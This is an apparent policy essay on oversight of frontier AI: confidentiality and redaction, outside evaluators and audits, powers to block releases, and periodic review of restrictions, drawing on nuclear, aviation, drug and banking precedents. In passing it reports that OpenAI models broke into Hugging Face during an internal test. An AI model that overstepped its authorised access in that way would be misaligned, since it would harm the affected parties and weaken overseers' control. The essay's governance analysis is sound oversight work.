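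In 2016, Congress tightened the rules for keeping information about industrial chemicals confidential. Companies must now usually justify their confidentiality claims, the Environmental Protection Agency must check a share of them, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. Ten years would be far too long for AI, where a training method may lose its value in one or two. If claims expired after a year, AI companies would have to explain why the information still needed protection.

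*Reasoned redaction* means removing only the harmful passages and explaining each removal. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asks for an index of the legal and factual grounds for everything withheld, which American courts have required since 1973. If officials say they can't separate the secret parts, the group asks how much of the document is secret and how that material is spread through it. The October list met the request only in part, because it gave reasons for each record but didn't show whether the sensitive material in the framework fills seven pages or two sentences. California requires somewhat more of AI developers, who must describe and justify the redactions in their published safety documents as far as they safely can.

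*Cleared reviewers* can check whether the explanation is honest. In the *Progressive* case, the magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances to read the government's secret evidence, but they couldn't discuss it with their clients. A reviewer of an AI plan needs permission to tell the public at least whether the redactions are justified and whether anything important is missing. The developer or agency should not be able to choose a reviewer on its own or dismiss one for disagreeing.

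*Release dates* prevent temporary secrets from becoming permanent by neglect. A date works well for internal advice and trade secrets. Software flaws are better disclosed after an event such as a repair, with a deadline in case the repair never comes. American classification rules have long included automatic declassification, generally after 25 years, but Restricted Data is exempt. An AI plan should allow a few similar exceptions, provided someone outside the agency must approve each renewal.

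The government could apply these remedies to its seven-page framework without revealing how the NSA tests a model. It could publish a general definition of a covered model and explain how a developer asks for a review, how long each stage takes, how officials choose trusted partners and who hears complaints. It could redact the passing score and any mention of particular networks, and give a reason beside each redaction. A judge could read both the redacted and the full versions. The White House has already published comparable details of the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House named the companies at a December meeting and gave the dates by which they should hire auditors and set minimum standards for their internal controls.

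## Giving an outside body the power to check or stop

Outsiders test many of the most capable AI models before release, but in the United States the developer normally decides what to do about the results. Proposals from 2026 would give some of that decision to a government agency, a licensed auditor or an industry body. They differ mainly on four questions:

- Who appoints the checker, and who pays?
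- What may the checker see: only the finished model, or also training runs, internal use and company records?
- Does the checker publish the findings, or can someone else keep them private?
- Can the checker block a release, reverse one or stop training?

An outside body that can't stop anything may still have influence if its findings reach someone who can. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have no power to close a nuclear plant. But in February 2006 the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December.

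The European Union already has the legal power to stop a model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the source code. It can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that refuses. No American law written for AI grants such extensive powers.

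### Two company proposals from June 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, is a blueprint for a federal law. The law would require CAISI to evaluate what the most capable models can do, how well their safeguards work and what risk remains before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

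Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would take effect only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity.

OpenAI also proposes two kinds of outside check that don't depend on a release. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety frameworks. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine security, internal use of powerful models and progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. They would report to CAISI, and the blueprint does not require them to publish their findings. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems without a recognised evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

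Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the framework would make testing mandatory for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, based it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The government could block a model that failed its tests, or reverse an earlier release.

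The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes further terms. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the rules taking effect, they would also hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

Good evidence supports assigning evaluators. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the idea in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The danger of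 an AI model is harder to measure than smoke, so a lenient AI evaluator has even more room to please a client.

The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state rules on the same frontier risks. It argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that testing the most advanced systems takes expertise and resources that no state can fully replicate. This is a good reason for the federal government to run the tests, but a weaker one for stopping a state from requiring audits. Anthropic would let Congress override state law only if the federal regime were at least as strict.

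OpenAI writes that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes, yet its blueprint leaves every release to the developer. The company could answer that CAISI would inform elected politicians, who could then pass stricter rules, but customers would already have the model by then. OpenAI's better argument is that testing needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". A new agency with a veto could make serious mistakes, either blocking models that should be released or allowing ones that should not.

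American drug law once had a deadline rather like OpenAI's. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within 60 days. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress changed the law the next year, and since then the agency has had to approve a drug before anyone can sell it.

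Kelsey could restart the review period or refuse the drug outright. CAISI would have neither power under the blueprint. A law could keep OpenAI's deadline but start the countdown only when the developer has handed over everything the evaluators need. It could also let the evaluators extend the deadline once if they find something alarming.

The FAA's experience with Boeing's 737 Max shows that a veto isn't enough either. The agency could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after most other countries had already done so. A regulator with the power to block an AI model needs its own engineers, or it will approve what the developer tells it to.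 The power to reverse a release is useful only for models kept on the developer's servers, not for open-weight models.

### Measurements and assessors that don't exist yet

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examined what it would take to make each provision of OpenAI's blueprint work. It found that the most important requirements rely on things that do not exist. There are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even cyber and biological capability, and there is no established profession of certified assessors. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to measure.

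The blueprint leaves some of its key terms undefined. "Severe risk" determines what developers must evaluate and which whistleblowers the law protects, but OpenAI does not say what counts as severe. The Institute compares "critical safety incident" with a similar term in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, whose meaning officials had still not settled four years later. OpenAI also limited incident reports to "deployed models". That wording would probably have excluded an incident a month later, when its models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

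The Institute worries most that Congress could override state laws before a capable federal evaluator exists. Overriding the laws can take a day, but building the evaluator takes years, and in the meantime the country could have neither working state rules nor a working federal evaluator. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until an independent auditor, such as the Government Accountability Office, confirms that the federal evaluator can test every covered model on time.

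Even then, the Institute notes, the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staffing because of the deadline. An administration that disliked testing could weaken the requirement by leaving posts empty, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

The Institute suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. Government testing would be more independent of the companies, but CAISI's independence from the White House is doubtful after officials told it to stop publishing its assessments. Private assessors who publish their own results would therefore be a useful second source.

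Anthropic's plan faces the same measurement problem. Under OpenAI's design a bad test misinforms the public, but under Anthropic's it could also keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through with official approval. This is a reason to start the veto where tests are most developed, such as in cybersecurity. Evaluators can already count how many systems a model breaks into, and OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in that area. Nobody can yet measure loss of control nearly as well, so a regulator could begin there by requiring reports and safeguards instead.

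### The White House accord and the planned Standards Authority

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 relies on checks that the companies arrange themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control, including internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It does not require the companies to publish the audits, so the public may never know whether an auditor found a serious problem.

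The board committee may matter more than the accord's legal status suggests. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety, and the case ended in a $237.5 million settlement. A director who read an auditor's warning about a model and ignored it could face a similar suit. But directors answer to shareholders, whose interests may differ from those of a hospital the model could be used to attack.

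Amodei welcomed the accord but does not think voluntary promises are enough. He argues that even one company breaking its commitments would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in a Greek trade publication.

The companies' other project is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of US stockbrokers. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported six days later that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input.

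The joint plan then stalled. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the laboratories first wanted federal oversight and then planned a body of their own. OpenAI had promised to build voluntary standards "with or without government support".

*谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gives the fullest description of the authority. The founders aimed to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It would turn the laboratories' earlier promises into specific standards, support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. As of September, they had not decided whether it would also test models itself, as CAISI does now. They had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming its chief executive. He was a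 White House adviser on AI until June 2026, and before that a partner at a venture capital firm.

FINRA has powers that the new authority would lack. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, which can fine a member or expel it. Expulsion usually ends the member's business as a broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its penalties. A developer could leave the AI authority and still release its next model, unless customers, insurers or a law made membership necessary.

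FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but they missed the largest investment fraud in American history, which he ran through an advisory business outside their jurisdiction. An AI authority that examined only released models would have a similar gap, since some of the greatest dangers come from models that only the developer's staff use.

The nuclear industry has a self-regulator too, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. It keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential. In 1988 its criticism of the management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania helped force out the owner's top executives. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had shut the plant the year before, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The executives would have found it easier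 to ignore the institute's criticism if the plant had still been earning money.

A standards body could do useful work without such a regulator, particularly by writing a common form for test results, but it could not safely be the only check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that whether a body like FINRA works for AI would depend on how it was designed. The founders have since made the most important design choice by planning to operate without a public overseer.

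### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who tests only the finished model can miss what happens during training. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies for long periods. Anthropic promised to give these evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams and to let them publish their findings with limited redactions. OpenAI made a matching promise. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

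Amodei's precedent was banking, where government examiners work inside large banks, but those examiners have more power than his evaluators would. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage, cites Julie Andersen Hill, a banking expert and dean of law at the University of Wyoming. She points out that examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and can close it in extreme cases. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill says they would look much like an internal compliance department if the company also chose them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions.

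The right to publish sets the evaluators apart from a compliance department, though Hill is right about the difference in power. A company that releases a model against its evaluators' published advice would have to defend that choice to customers, insurers and perhaps a jury. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, confirms that evaluators have no veto but says they can still force the developer to make an informed decision. To judge a whole system, evaluators may need more than the model, such as its instructions, its permissions and logs of what it tried to do.

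How much outside evaluators see is in dispute. thezvi, a critic who supports the idea, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are letting evaluators in but have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that an evaluator would learn much from a company's written risk assessment if the company treated it as a formality. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one document to comply with California law but works from a separate safety policy. An evaluator with real access could compare the documents with what staff do.

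It is also hard to keep evaluators independent of the company they evaluate. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator, and critics have accused Anthropic of conflicts of interest over the groups it suggested. Paying evaluators from a common fund would help, as would preventing the company from ending a placement because it disliked a report.

American nuclear plants have had something like this since the late 1970s, when the NRC began stationing inspectors at them. The NRC pays the inspectors, rotates them and publishes their reports. It can also shut a plant, although it has sometimes hesitated. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio and drafted an order to close it by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only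 a lining about a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown partly out of concern about the owner's costs.

An AI regulator would face the same pressure over a model worth billions of dollars. A law can reduce that pressure by listing in advance the findings that automatically stop a release, such as proof that outsiders can steal the model. Officials would then have to justify letting the release continue.

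### Audits in Illinois and California

From January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to have outside audits. The unredacted reports will stay private, and an auditor won't be able to block a model. California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024.

An auditor usually checks whether a company did what it promised, so a developer with a vague safety framework could pass easily while one with strict promises might fail over a minor breach. Audits are most useful when someone other than the company writes the standard. They also depend on the auditor's willingness to displease a client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors and by restricting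 the other services they could sell to the companies they audit.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 covered who may check AI developers. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. The proposal is modest, but without something like it, a developer can hire anyone and call the result an audit. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models as safe. The developer of a certified model would have gained a defence if sued over injury or property damage.

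That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. It would have left an injured person to bear the loss from a certifier's mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that developers should remain liable even when they are regulated. OpenAI opposes blanket protection for developers, though the Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI states only the general principle. Amodei goes a little further, proposing that compliance with the rules alone should not protect a company from liability.

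### Federal bills and the proposals of 30 November

At the start of December 2026, no federal law required anyone outside a company to test its frontier models before release. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled. Representative Josh Gottheimer's review bill and Representative Ted Lieu's shutdown bill were still pending at the end of November.

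Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill sets a federal minimum and treats recursive self-improvement as a separate kind of catastrophic risk. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse with the current Congress, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. California may move first, since its latest proposals include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories.

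On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in some detail:

1. Frontier companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that carried unacceptable risk.
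3. Every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model could not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could block a model whose capabilities had passed a set threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency, such as the renamed CAISI, would set the thresholds.

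This goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which applied the power to block to releases. Stopping a training run could prevent the escape or theft of a dangerous model that the company never meant to sell. It would also require officials to judge a model before anyone can fully test it. Amodei did not propose figures for the thresholds, which will be the hardest part to agree on.

Anthropic has voluntarily started doing some of this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company bars new frontier models from research on their successors for 14 days, again with an exception for safety work. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Diario TI describes these steps as experiments, with no promise to make them permanent. The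 14-day bar is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. He may be reluctant to wait that long while his competitors don't.

Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They offer two principles and propose capability thresholds, but name no body to enforce them. In September OpenAI had asked Congress for more specific measures, including independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such gates normally imply that someone can block deployment, which the June blueprint had ruled out, so legislators should ask OpenAI whether it has changed its mind.

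By early December both November proposals were still essays rather than bills. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposal, but according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, the Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. Amodei also backed three bills on exports of chips and related technology, which members of Congress were negotiating to include in the annual defence bill. These were more likely to pass in 2026, but they would not create an outside check on American developers.

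### Limits on officials and on incumbents

A body with the power to stop a dangerous model can also use that power against a competitor's model or one the president dislikes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government has published no limits on its discretion. The June order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models supports this objection, because the government gave no detailed public reasons for it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a related complaint about Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

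This criticism is fair, especially when applied to the proposal to let an agency like CAISI set thresholds. If the White House controlled the thresholds through CAISI, it could decide which companies could train their next models. But leaving this power out of an AI statute does not remove it, since the June order did not rely on one. A statute could at least define when officials may act and who can overrule them.

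Aviation law has a procedure worth copying. The FAA can suspend an airline's or manufacturer's certificate immediately in an emergency. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there was an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide any full appeal within 60. If Anthropic had been given this right when it received its letter on 12 June, it could have had an answer by 19 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, before any outside body had ruled on them.

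AI companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Le Pogam argues that rules for frontier laboratories with large legal teams let these incumbents write the terms and then keep newcomers out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the planned authority of being a "cartel". Hill adds that constant supervision is expensive, so it can favour large companies that can absorb the cost.

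These rules would apply only to the largest developers, so they would cost a small company nothing until it trained a frontier model. It would then have to hire auditors under standards that its biggest rivals wrote. The rules can also affect competition among the largest developers. Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay. A compulsory waiting period would slow Google too, and Anthropic has just become a public company with shareholders to satisfy. Anthropic's proposal may still be right, since a rule that helps the company can also protect everyone else.

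Several measures would make it harder for established companies to abuse their position. Smaller developers, software users and independent scientists could hold most of the votes on standards, and a public agency could approve each standard after taking comments. A public fund could pay for a small company's first evaluation. The agency could also publish how many models it reviewed, delayed and refused, and how long each decision took, which would show whether newcomers wait longer than established companies.

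### The designs side by side

| Design | Who appoints the checker | What it may see | Who publishes | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | The model, including source code | No general duty to publish evaluations | Yes, by requesting restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Government for release tests; developers hire auditors | The model and its safeguards before release; internal use at intervals | The developer, for release tests | No, and a missed deadline allows release |
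| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Government tests; developers also hire evaluators through a rating and assignment system | Models in the main risk areas | The developer, in summaries and six-monthly risk reports | Yes, before or after release |
| White House accord, signed September 2026 | The company | Mainly the company's internal controls | Nobody has to | No |
| Standards Authority, planned | Its member companies set auditors' qualifications | Models before release; further access undecided | Undecided | No legal power |
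| Embedded evaluators, begun at Anthropic | The company | In principle, what internal risk teams see | The evaluators, with limited redactions | No |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | Evidence of compliance | Unredacted reports stay private | No |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private certifiers designated by the attorney general | What certification requires | Certifiers report to the state each year | No, but they can withdraw certification |
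| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators | Training, internal use and release | Unsettled | Yes, including training and internal use |
| OpenAI's principles, November 2026 | No body named | Unsettled | Unsettled | Proposes limits but names no enforcer |

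## Reviewing the plan on a schedule

A developer restricts a capability based on the evidence it has at the time, but that evidence changes when, for example, software makers fix flaws in their products, a rival releases a similar model without limits, or someone finds a way around the safeguards. A periodic review is useful only if the reviewers are free to respond by tightening, relaxing, extending or ending the restriction.

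OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers could reasonably lead to any of these results:

| Decision | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Tighten | Thieves have taken over a tester's account, or a tester has attacked someone else's network |
| Relax | Monitoring has found little misuse, and hospitals and utilities have installed the most urgent repairs |
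| Extend | Testers are still finding serious flaws faster than maintainers can fix them |
| End | Anyone can download a model with the same abilities, so the limit only slows down defenders |

Reviewers also need to give reasons that their successors can check. Suppose they extend the limit because maintainers have fixed only 40% of the serious flaws reported to them. Six months later, anyone can ask what the figure is now. If they extend it because "significant risks remain", nobody can show that the reason no longer applies. A full record would include the evidence, the options the reviewers rejected, any dissent and the date of the next review.

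Reviewers should relax a restriction in steps and ask for much stronger evidence before any irreversible step, such as publishing a model's parameters.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a newly found software flaw or keep it for spying. "Equities" here means the interests each agency has at stake. The current charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless the government has a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw.

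Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board. They are the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Management and Budget, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and also runs the board's secretariat. An official from the National Security Council takes the chair. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes most of the procedure:

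1. The agency that has the flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. The agencies try to agree. If they can't, the board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to tell the software's maker.
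5. If the board withholds the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year. If officials learn that criminals or a foreign government are using the flaw, the members have one business day to decide again.

The charter's defensive criteria include how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage that would cause, and whether users would install a patch. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for spying or policing, and considers relations with companies and other countries. It can choose an option between full disclosure and full secrecy, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

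AI planners could copy several of these features, such as starting from a stated preference and combining a yearly review with a faster one after bad news. But outsiders have very little evidence of how well the process works. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress a classified report every year on how many flaws agencies submitted for review, excluded from review and disclosed. The director must also publish an appendix giving the number disclosed and the number that makers are known to have patched.

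Only one appendix seems to be public, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. The board was considering 29 of them for the first time and had earlier decided to keep the other ten secret. The office couldn't say how many were patched because the intelligence agencies don't collect that number, so nobody can tell how much the disclosures improved security.

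The ten reversals are the best public evidence that the yearly review can change a decision, but the public doesn't know how long the agencies had kept those flaws secret or why they changed their minds. Officials have said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that was true of the new submissions in 2023, the board withheld about three of them. The public can't check this because the appendix doesn't give the total number reviewed.

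The process also exempts agencies from submitting flaws that they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding. Agencies must report exempt flaws to the chair, and the other members learn how many each agency has excluded. An agency that expects to lose a vote therefore has a reason to buy a flaw on confidential terms instead of finding one itself. An AI plan would have the same loophole if it exempted models that a developer supplies under confidential contracts.

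Critics quoted by Zero Day raise further problems. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 appendix, complains that the public can't tell how often the agencies that hack outvote those that defend networks. Civil liberties groups note that nobody on the board represents the public. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the board can judge the risk of a flaw well, because even software makers often don't know which medical devices or bank machines contain their code.

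The rules have little legal force. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, says that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the software flaws it knew about, and not in the way the first charter required. Congress has since required the reports, but the process is still a policy that a president can change. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, fears that an administration that favors hacking could reverse the preference for disclosure.

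The NSA's handling of a flaw in Microsoft Windows shows what can happen when an agency keeps a flaw secret too long. The agency had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years when thieves obtained its hacking tools. It warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tools in April. In May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch. The warning helped, but some of those hospitals would probably have been safe if the agency had given it a year earlier.

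AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret because other people are more likely to find it too. In 2017 researchers at RAND studied a collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of them in a year. By November 2026 Anthropic was reporting that the rate of rediscovery was rising. Healey and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the government must change its process to handle the large number of flaws AI will find. The board's reason for withholding a flaw may be out of date well before the flaw's yearly review.

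### Treaty conferences and annual declarations

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and for how long. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and they still hold a conference about every five years to review how well it is working. Countries without nuclear weapons lost some bargaining power with the extension, because the nuclear powers no longer needed their votes to keep the treaty in force.

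The conferences adopt a final document only if no country objects. According to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), they last did so in 2010, when they agreed on 64 actions. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for talks on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked the document over references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which its troops had occupied.

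The 2026 conference also failed, after four weeks and four drafts. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes how the drafts grew weaker as the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, looked for words that everyone could accept. Later drafts dropped criticism of countries expanding their arsenals and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. A paragraph on Iran stayed in. The American delegate blamed Iran for the failure, while the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes it to references to Iran's programme that the United States insisted on including.

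*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may prove right, but the treaty's obligations remain in force whether or not a conference reaches agreement. An AI plan should likewise keep its safeguards in force when a review deadlocks. It should not copy the unanimity rule, which lets any one of 191 members block a conclusion. Reviewers of a restriction could instead decide by majority and publish the minority's reasons. The next treaty conference is in 2031, and five years is too long for any AI plan to go without a review.

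Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also exchange declarations every year, under an agreement they made in 1986. They expanded the forms in 1991. Each government is supposed to report its high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws and any past weapons programme. Participation rose from roughly four in ten members in the early 2010s (about 70 of some 165) to a little over half in the early 2020s (about 100 of some 185). Governments choose whether to publish their declarations, and many let only other members see them.

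A government that doesn't submit its declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention faces no penalty, and no inspectors check the declarations that others submit. The Soviet Union submitted declarations in the late 1980s while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Honest governments can still reassure one another with their declarations, and a sudden gap in a country's reports may prompt useful questions. But a plan that relies on regular reports from AI developers needs a consequence for missing a report and someone who can check what the reports contain.

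### How AI companies revise their frameworks

AI companies mostly review their own rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, but the developers decide whether to change anything. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of terms such as "frontier model", though the legislature would have to make any changes.

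OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows executives, senior safety and security staff and an internal advisory group to propose changes to it. The legal department oversees the process and determines which changes are necessary. Important changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which does not necessarily mean that either must approve them. Nobody outside the company has a vote. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, and to assess the whole framework at least every 12 months.

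OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It won't update a report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception saves work on a model that will soon be obsolete, but customers may keep using the old model for a year, and a developer that releases models often could invoke the exception repeatedly.

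Anthropic's change of February 2026 was more controversial. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that unconditional pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to follow the stricter industry recommendations in some cases where it is confident that other relevant developers are following them.

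Anthropic defends this with the serious argument that the total danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough. The new version therefore calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, rather than a fixed set of safety levels.

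In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months, which is fairly frequent by the standards of other fields. The reports must explain how the company decided whether to continue developing and deploying its models. They cover public models, as well as internal models that pose significant extra risk, such as any that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress on them in public.

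thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defends the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have got the impression of a binding promise.

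*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a middle position. It favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This concern is reasonable because eleven other companies had by then adopted frameworks like Anthropic's.

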